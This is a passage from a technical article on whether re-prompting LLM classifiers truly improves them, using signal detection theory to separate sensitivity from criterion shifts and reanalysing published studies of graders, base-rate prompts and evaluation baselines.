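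The number of labelled items needed depends on which policies the evaluator wants to compare. In the first scenario, revising the flagged posts recovers 30 answers and spoils 5. The net gain of 25 has a 95% interval of about 14 to 36, so a thousand posts are enough to show that this policy beats keeping every answer. It beats revising everything by only 5 posts, or half a percentage point, because revising the unflagged posts spoils 35 answers and recovers 30. That difference could easily be chance, and confirming it would take about 10,000 labelled posts. With fewer, the platform could still prefer to revise only the flagged posts because doing so costs a fifth as much.

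The evaluator should also try using the same number of extra responses for a majority vote over fresh attempts, since voting beat debate in experiments by Huang and colleagues when both used the same number of responses. The second pass should also be compared with human review, which would be a much better choice if the platform could afford it. Reviewers who were always right would correct all 100 errors among the flagged posts, compared with a net gain of 25 from the second pass in the better scenario.

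## Does higher accuracy after re-prompting mean better decisions?

Suppose the platform asks its classifier about all thousand posts again, and accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. The model may now be better at telling posts that break the rule from posts that don't. It may also just be answering "yes" less often, which raises accuracy when few posts break the rule. Or the evaluator may have scored the two passes differently. We can't tell which of these happened from accuracy alone.

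### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a classifier distinguishes the classes from where it sets its threshold for answering "yes". It assumes that the classifier has some amount of evidence that each post breaks the rule, and that it answers "yes" when this evidence exceeds the threshold. Posts that break the rule have more evidence on average than posts that don't, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the two groups' averages, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

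An evaluator can estimate both from the hit rate H, the share of rule-breaking posts that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless posts that get one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the classifier answers "yes" equally often to both kinds of post. A positive c means that it is biased toward answering "no".

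Suppose that 100 of the thousand posts break the rule, and that the second pass only raises the criterion from 0 to 0.5.

| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts caught (of 100) | 80 | 63 |
| False alarms (of 900 harmless posts) | 180 | 81 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| d′ | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 |

Accuracy rises by 8 points, although the model is no better at telling posts that break the rule from posts that don't. If 500 of the posts had broken the rule, the same shift would have lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. A program that answered "no" to every post would score 90% here, which is higher than the model's accuracy on either pass.

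A stricter criterion can still be an improvement. In the table, the platform misses 17 more violations but raises 99 fewer false alarms, which is better overall if a miss is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. In general, if a miss is k times as bad, the platform should label a post "yes" when the probability of a violation exceeds 1/(1 + k). But it could apply a stricter criterion without a second pass, by raising the cut-off for "yes" on the first pass's label probabilities.

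Models with similar accuracy can also make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues compared two small open models on When2Call, a test of whether a model should call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The first needed a looser criterion for calling the tool and the second a stricter one, so giving both the same prompt to "reconsider" would probably have helped one and harmed the other.

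### What changes when the prompt changes

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of what a prompt changes. Laubrock asked six open models, each in versions before and after assistant training, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models also returned a graded preference between the two answers, so Laubrock could calculate sensitivity from AUROC as d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), which doesn't depend on the decision threshold.

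Telling the models that 80% rather than 20% of the texts came from an AI moved the criterion by an average of 1.19 and d′ by 0.14. Reversing the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction. In 24 of the 72 base-rate comparisons, the criterion couldn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough in every condition, the criterion moved reliably each time, while d′ moved reliably in only three.

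These changes in d′ are much smaller than the changes in criterion, but they are not negligible. The models performed close to chance on this task, and several ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, so a shift of 0.14 could be large relative to their sensitivity. Laubrock therefore compares models only on identical prompts and averages over both orders of the options.

Stating the base rate also shifted the criterion by an unpredictable amount. If the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer adds ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. Five of the six assistant models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. For Gemma 3 4B, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence stating the base rate gave the human share first. A platform that tells its classifier "about 10% of posts break this rule" may therefore overshoot the threshold it wanted.

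Labelled examples were more useful than base rates. With 16 examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 12 of the 17 combinations of model and text type that Laubrock tested. Examples give the model new information about which features go with which label, whereas a base rate gives no information about any particular text.

A criterion can also reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant "use it". For four of 16 models, a preference for answering "No" explained nearly all of the apparent caution, while the other 12 remained cautious after accounting for that preference. Asking whether the referee post breaks the rule, and then whether it complies, would be an easy way to check a moderation prompt for the same problem.

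Raising the temperature can change both a model's criterion and how well the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature changes only the criterion, since it rescales the model's probabilities without changing the evidence behind them. The test used 168,000 answers to factual questions from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two groups were right and wrong answers, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion as expected, but it also raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15.

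Over the same temperature range, the accuracy of one model, the base version of Llama-3-8B, fell from 59.2% to 33.6% on trivia questions. Temperature changes which answer the model samples, so Cacioli was measuring confidence in a different and worse set of answers at each setting. The log-probabilities of right and wrong answers were further apart, but many more answers were wrong. An evaluator who runs the second pass at a different temperature from the first can't attribute the change in accuracy to the request to reconsider.

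Cautious wording can also change sensitivity, not just the criterion. In Cacioli's experiment, telling the models in the system prompt to answer conservatively lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25 and moved the criterion by no more than 0.11, the opposite of the intended effect. However, these models are small by current standards, and the criterion here concerns confidence in an answer rather than a choice between labels.

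### Telling a grader that it is too strict

*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) provides an unusually complete test of re-prompting. Its classifier rates a single step of a mathematical solution as sound or unsound. The steps come from PRM800K, a dataset in which human raters judged each step of solutions to competition problems. The study counts a step as unsound if the raters called it wrong or neutral. The paper calls the classifier GPT-5-mini, but its settings list gpt-5.4-mini.

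The method has four stages:

1. Experts label a sample of steps, and a program compares the grader's ratings with theirs.
2. The program turns the grader's bias into plain text. The main prompt begins, "You predict 83.1% of steps correct, but the true rate is 91.3%". It adds the bias for particular kinds of step, and notes that the grader is too strict late in a solution.
3. The grader rates new steps with this message in its prompt.
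4. Two checks decide whether to run the second pass and whether to keep its ratings.

The grader was too strict. Over the whole collection, it rated 59.9% of steps in the last fifth of a solution as sound, while the experts rated 92.1% as sound. On the 1,000 steps used for the main test, one round of feedback raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. The calibration gap, the difference between the shares of steps that the grader and the experts rated as sound, fell from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points.

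But 91.6% of those steps were sound, so a classifier that always answered "sound" would have been 91.6% accurate. The published figures are enough to recover the counts behind the accuracy.

| | First ratings | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound steps caught (of 84) | 18 | 17 |
| Unsound steps missed | 66 | 67 |
| False alarms (of 916 sound steps) | 144 | 76 |
| Sound steps rated sound | 772 | 840 |

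These counts reproduce the paper's results exactly. For example, accuracy after feedback is (17 + 840) / 1,000, or 85.7%, and the share of steps rated sound is (67 + 840) / 1,000, or 90.7%, which is 0.9 points below the true rate. The paper scores the detection of unsound steps with F1, which combines the share of unsound steps caught with the share of "unsound" ratings that are right. F1 rose 32%, from 0.146 to 0.192, entirely because there were fewer false alarms; the grader caught one fewer unsound step than before.

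Much of the accuracy gain was possible without rereading the steps. Of the grader's 162 initial "unsound" ratings, 144 were wrong, so switching one at random to "sound" would be right 89% of the time. The table compares the feedback with methods that don't reread the text and with a small model that the researchers trained on 1,000 labelled steps. The accuracies come from their paper, and the other columns are calculated from its figures.

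| Method | Unsound steps caught | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 18 | 144 | 79.0% | 0.21 |
| Feedback and re-grading | 17 | 76 | 85.7% | 0.55 |
| Ratings adjusted to the true overall rate | 7 | 77 | 84.6% | 0.00 |
| Random flips within each type of step (average) | 5.5 | 54.5 | 86.7% | 0.04 |
| Always "sound" | 0 | 0 | 91.6% | undefined |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained on labelled steps | 29 | 131 | 81.4% | 0.67 |

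The random flips were more accurate than the re-grading but lost more than two-thirds of the correct detections. Re-grading kept nearly all of them, so the grader must have used the content of the steps when it changed its ratings. Feedback is therefore a better choice than random flips for finding errors, despite its lower accuracy.

For a user who considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad, answering "sound" every time is still the best policy in the table. The re-graded ratings are better than that policy only if a missed error is at least 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm (76 / 17). For the first ratings, the ratio had to be at least 8, so the feedback made the grader useful to more people.

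### Did the grader get better at finding errors?

Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that feedback moves the grader's threshold without improving its ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones. Their main evidence is that accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3% on a balanced subset of the 84 unsound steps and 84 randomly chosen sound ones.

That is a change from 96 correct ratings to 98, which is too small to support a conclusion either way. The subset was also unrepresentative. Its published scores imply six initial false alarms among its 84 sound steps, or 7%, compared with 16% among all 916 sound steps. The subset therefore had few false alarms to eliminate, and the number fell to three. Balanced accuracy rose more over all 1,000 steps, from 52.9% to 56.0%.

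The rise in d′ from 0.21 to 0.55 appears to contradict the researchers' conclusion. If the grader had only moved its threshold, it would have caught about 10 unsound steps at its new false-alarm rate. It caught 17, so the apparent improvement depends on about seven steps. Treating the two passes as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the change in d′ of about −0.1 to 0.8. Both passes rated the same steps, so a paired calculation could give a narrower interval, but the paper does not report the step-by-step changes needed for one.

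The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out in both classes. Cacioli found unequal spread in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. If the evidence varied more for unsound steps than for sound ones, by as much as in the most extreme of those cases, a change of threshold alone would leave about 14 catches, and the improvement would shrink to three steps. If the evidence varied more for sound steps, a change of threshold alone would leave fewer than 10 catches, and the improvement would look larger.

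The other experiments in the paper are more informative. Their accuracies, calibration gaps and F1 scores are enough to recover approximate counts for each.

| Steps re-graded | Unsound steps caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 18 → 17 | 144 → 76 | 0.21 → 0.55 |
| Same steps, graded by GLM-5.2 | 13 → 10 | 85 → 51 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Late steps only (82 unsound) | 30 → 20 | 236 → 147 | 0.31 → 0.30 |
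| Steps from new problems (95 unsound) | 15 → 6 | 140 → 78 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| ProcessBench (about 2,150 unsound) | 1,690 → 1,390 | 2,610 → 1,460 | 1.70 → 1.65 |

ProcessBench, another collection of mathematical solutions with marked errors, has by far the most unsound steps of these tests. On it, d′ hardly changed, while the criterion for calling a step unsound rose from about 0.06 to 0.45, which is almost exactly what a change of threshold alone would produce. The researchers' conclusion is therefore probably right for mathematical steps, and the higher d′ in the main test is probably mostly due to chance.

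The ProcessBench result also shows why higher accuracy need not mean better decisions. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.6%, and F1 rose as well. The grader raised about 1,160 fewer false alarms but missed about 300 more errors. If someone uses the grader to screen solutions before publishing them, and a missed error is more than about four times as bad for them as a false alarm, the less accurate ratings were better.

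A larger test on PRM800K could have answered the question for that collection. If the rates in the main test held, about 170 unsound steps would have been enough to put the interval for d′ above zero. The researchers repeated the experiment on 5,000 other steps, which should include about 420 unsound ones, but they report only the gain in accuracy (6.2 points), the gains for two kinds of step, and a correlation across step types.

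Their tests of different messages also suggest that the grader mainly responded to the stated rate. A message that reported only the overall gap gave an average accuracy of 85.3% over four runs, compared with 84.1% for the full message, which added details about step types and position. As in Laubrock's experiment, the most effective part of the prompt contained no information about any particular item.

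### Two checks and two Mind2Web sets

Feedback can make a well-calibrated grader worse, so the method runs a second pass only if the grader's bias, measured against the expert labels, exceeds both 2 percentage points and two standard errors. After that pass, it measures the calibration gap on a fresh labelled batch of 100 to 500 steps and restores the old ratings unless the gap has shrunk.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues tried these rules on three tasks outside mathematics, with 500 steps in each test set. They built two versions of one task, Mind2Web, which involves judging the actions of a program that uses websites.

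| Test set | Accuracy | Calibration gap | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science) | 94.2% → 96.6% | 5.8 → 3.4 points | Run and keep |
| Mind2Web, calibration set | 10.8% → 97.4% | 89.2 → 2.6 points | Run and keep |
| Mind2Web, balanced set | 50.8% → 61.0% | 0.4 → 38.6 points | Skip |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 94.4% → 94.0% | 4.8 → 4.8 points | Run, then undo |

The largest gain in the paper, 86.6 points on the first Mind2Web set, is probably the least informative. In both passes, accuracy and the calibration gap add up to exactly 100%, so every mistake was a false alarm, and the set may not contain any unsound actions. The same is true of EntailmentBank. If there are no unsound steps, a grader that always answers "sound" scores 100%, and the test can't show whether feedback made the grader miss more errors.

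By contrast, on the balanced Mind2Web set, the grader's accuracy started at chance, but it rated about the right share of actions as sound, so the first check does not trigger the second pass. When the researchers ran the second pass anyway, accuracy rose by 10.2 points but the calibration gap grew to 38.6, which they describe as over-correction.

If half of the 500 actions were unsound, as the set's name implies, 194 of the 195 remaining errors were of one kind. Most likely the grader now correctly flagged 56 of the 250 unsound actions and wrongly flagged one sound action, after initially rating both classes almost alike. Discrimination would then have improved greatly, with d′ rising from near 0 to about 1.9. The exact value is unreliable because it comes from one run with no published counts, but base rates can't explain a 10-point gain when the classes are equally common.

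The checks miss such a case because they compare only overall rates. A coin toss would have a calibration gap near zero on the balanced set and so pass as well calibrated. On PRM800K, the random flips that destroyed error detection would probably pass both checks too. A user who cares about finding errors should therefore also require that the second pass catches enough unsound steps in the fresh labelled batch. That batch would need to be larger, since 100 PRM800K steps contain only about eight unsound ones.

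### The denominator can create a gain

The score can also rise because the evaluator counts flagged items differently. In the original thousand-post example, accuracy is 70% if each of the 200 flags counts as an error. The platform then asks the model about the flagged posts again, without the "uncertain" option, and the model gets 100 of them right. Accuracy rises to 80%, so the second pass seems to have added 10 points.

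But forcing a label on all thousand posts in one pass would also have scored 80%. The platform sent 1,200 prompts instead of 1,000 and ended up with the same labels. Accuracy rose because re-prompting removed the "uncertain" answers, which the evaluator had been scoring as wrong, not because the model corrected itself.

| How flags count in the first score | First score | After asking again | Apparent change |
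|---|---|---|---|
| As errors | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Left out | 87.5% | 80% | −7.5 points |
| Replaced by forced answers | 80% | 80% | None |

The middle row is misleading in the opposite direction, because the second pass seems to do harm only by answering the items first labeled "uncertain". If the first pass forced an answer for every item and only the second allowed "uncertain", the same 7.5 points would appear as a gain without any label being corrected.

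The "Unknown" experiments by Ling and colleagues show how large the effect can be. On the FLD logic puzzles, GPT-5.4-nano scored 61.9% in a single pass with only two options, and 23.2% with "Unknown" as a third. Adding the flagged puzzles that it got right when asked again brings the second score to about 60%. Someone who left out the two-option score could report that asking again raised accuracy by 36 points.

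Answers that the software can't read have the same effect as flags. If 50 of the thousand answers to the first prompt are unreadable and the second prompt asks for a single digit, accuracy can rise by up to 5 points because of the format alone. An evaluator can avoid these problems by reporting the number of right, wrong, flagged and unreadable answers before and after the second pass, for the same thousand items.

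### Choosing the second prompt on the test labels

Researchers usually try several versions of a second prompt because the first seldom works. If they choose the best version on the same items they use for the final result, it looks better than it is, as happens when they choose the best of several thresholds on one sample.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 second prompts on the thousand posts. Each prompt changes 60 labels, and each change is as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Each prompt's expected net gain is therefore zero, but the actual gain varies with a standard deviation of √60, or about 8 posts. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will on average appear to gain about 14 posts, or 1.4 percentage points. With a test set of 200 posts and 12 changes per prompt, the best would on average appear to gain about 3.2 points, which is at least as large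 as many of the gains reported for second passes.

Test labels can also leak into the wording of the prompt, as when an evaluator notices that the model wrongly labels many jokes as threats, adds "do not treat jokes as threats" and tests on the same posts. Even telling the model that 90% of posts follow the rule can shift its threshold for flagging posts to suit this test set, and the gain will disappear on a platform where half of the reviewed posts break the rule.

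The main prompt in *LUCID* used expert labels for all 594,690 steps in the collection, including the 1,000 test steps. The test steps are too small a share of the total to have changed the stated rates much, so the leak is minor. In practice, though, no user would have so many labels. When the message was based on 1,000 separate steps, accuracy was 84.3% in one set of runs and 84.5% in another, compared with 85.7% for the main prompt. Murugaboopathy and colleagues attribute differences of this size to variations in the software and the text around the prompt. That is plausible, but if a change in formatting can shift accuracy by 1 to 2 points, an evaluator must also choose the formatting before looking at the test labels.

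The remedy is to write and choose the second prompt on one labelled set and report its result on another.

### Baselines for a second pass

Each of these false gains can be detected by comparing it with a simple baseline. The table uses the earlier example, in which 100 of the thousand posts break the rule and the second pass only makes the model stricter.

| Method | Rule-breaking posts caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
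|---|---|---|---|
| One forced pass | 80 | 180 | 80% |
| Second pass | 63 | 81 | 88% |
| First pass with a stricter cut-off | 63 | 81 | 88% |
| Random switches from "yes" to "no" | 44 | 100 | 84% |
| "No" for every post | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Comparing re-prompting with a single pass in which the model must label every item removes the denominator effect, because both accuracies are then calculated over the same items. The single-pass prompt should include any instructions that the second prompt adds, since Huang and colleagues found that these instructions can account for the whole gain.

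Applying a stricter cut-off to the first pass tests whether the second pass did more than make the classifier stricter. The evaluator uses the first pass's label probabilities to choose a cut-off that gives as many "yes" labels as the second pass, here 144. If the second pass catches more rule-breaking posts than this cut-off does, it has separated the classes better. In this example both catch 63, so the second pass did no better than the stricter cut-off. The evaluator can set the cut-off from the second pass's total of "yes" labels, but a platform that wants to use the cut-off instead of a second pass would need labelled data to choose it.

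This baseline requires a score with enough distinct values. The grader in *LUCID* returned only "sound" or "unsound", so the adjustment to the true rate could not rank detections by confidence and discarded good and bad ones alike. This made it a weaker baseline than a cut-off on a graded score would have been. Asking the grader for a probability in the first pass would have allowed a fairer comparison.

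The evaluator can use content-blind flips as a baseline even when the model returns only a label. The evaluator counts how many "yes" labels the second pass changed to "no" and how many "no" labels it changed to "yes", then makes the same numbers of changes at random and averages the accuracy over many draws. In the table, 116 random changes raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, half of the second pass's gain, because most of the original "yes" labels were false alarms. If the second pass doesn't beat the random flips, it chose which labels to change no better than chance. But beating them is not enough, because the second pass in the table does so easily and still discriminates no better than the first. The evaluator therefore needs the cut-off comparison as well.

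Giving every item the more common label requires no model. When one class is rare, classifiers are often less accurate than this baseline, as all the graders in the PRM800K comparison were. People usually run a classifier to find the rare class, so this result mainly indicates that accuracy is the wrong measure.

The last baseline is a majority vote with the same compute, which Huang and colleagues compared with debate. A first pass and two revisions should be compared with a vote over three fresh forced answers. If each answer were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the vote would be right 89.6% of the time. The real gain will be smaller because a model repeats many of its errors. For example, if it is consistently too strict, the vote will be too. The evaluator should give both methods the same total number of tokens, because a revision prompt also contains the earlier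 answer.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues did not include a vote as a baseline. Their second pass over 1,000 steps cost about $0.30, but they estimate that the 1,000 expert labels it relied on cost $500. A vote needs no labels, so a comparison at equal cost would have to either allow the vote many more responses or give it the same labels to choose a cut-off on the share of "unsound" votes. The second option would combine voting with a shifted threshold and is probably the hardest baseline for a method of this kind to beat.
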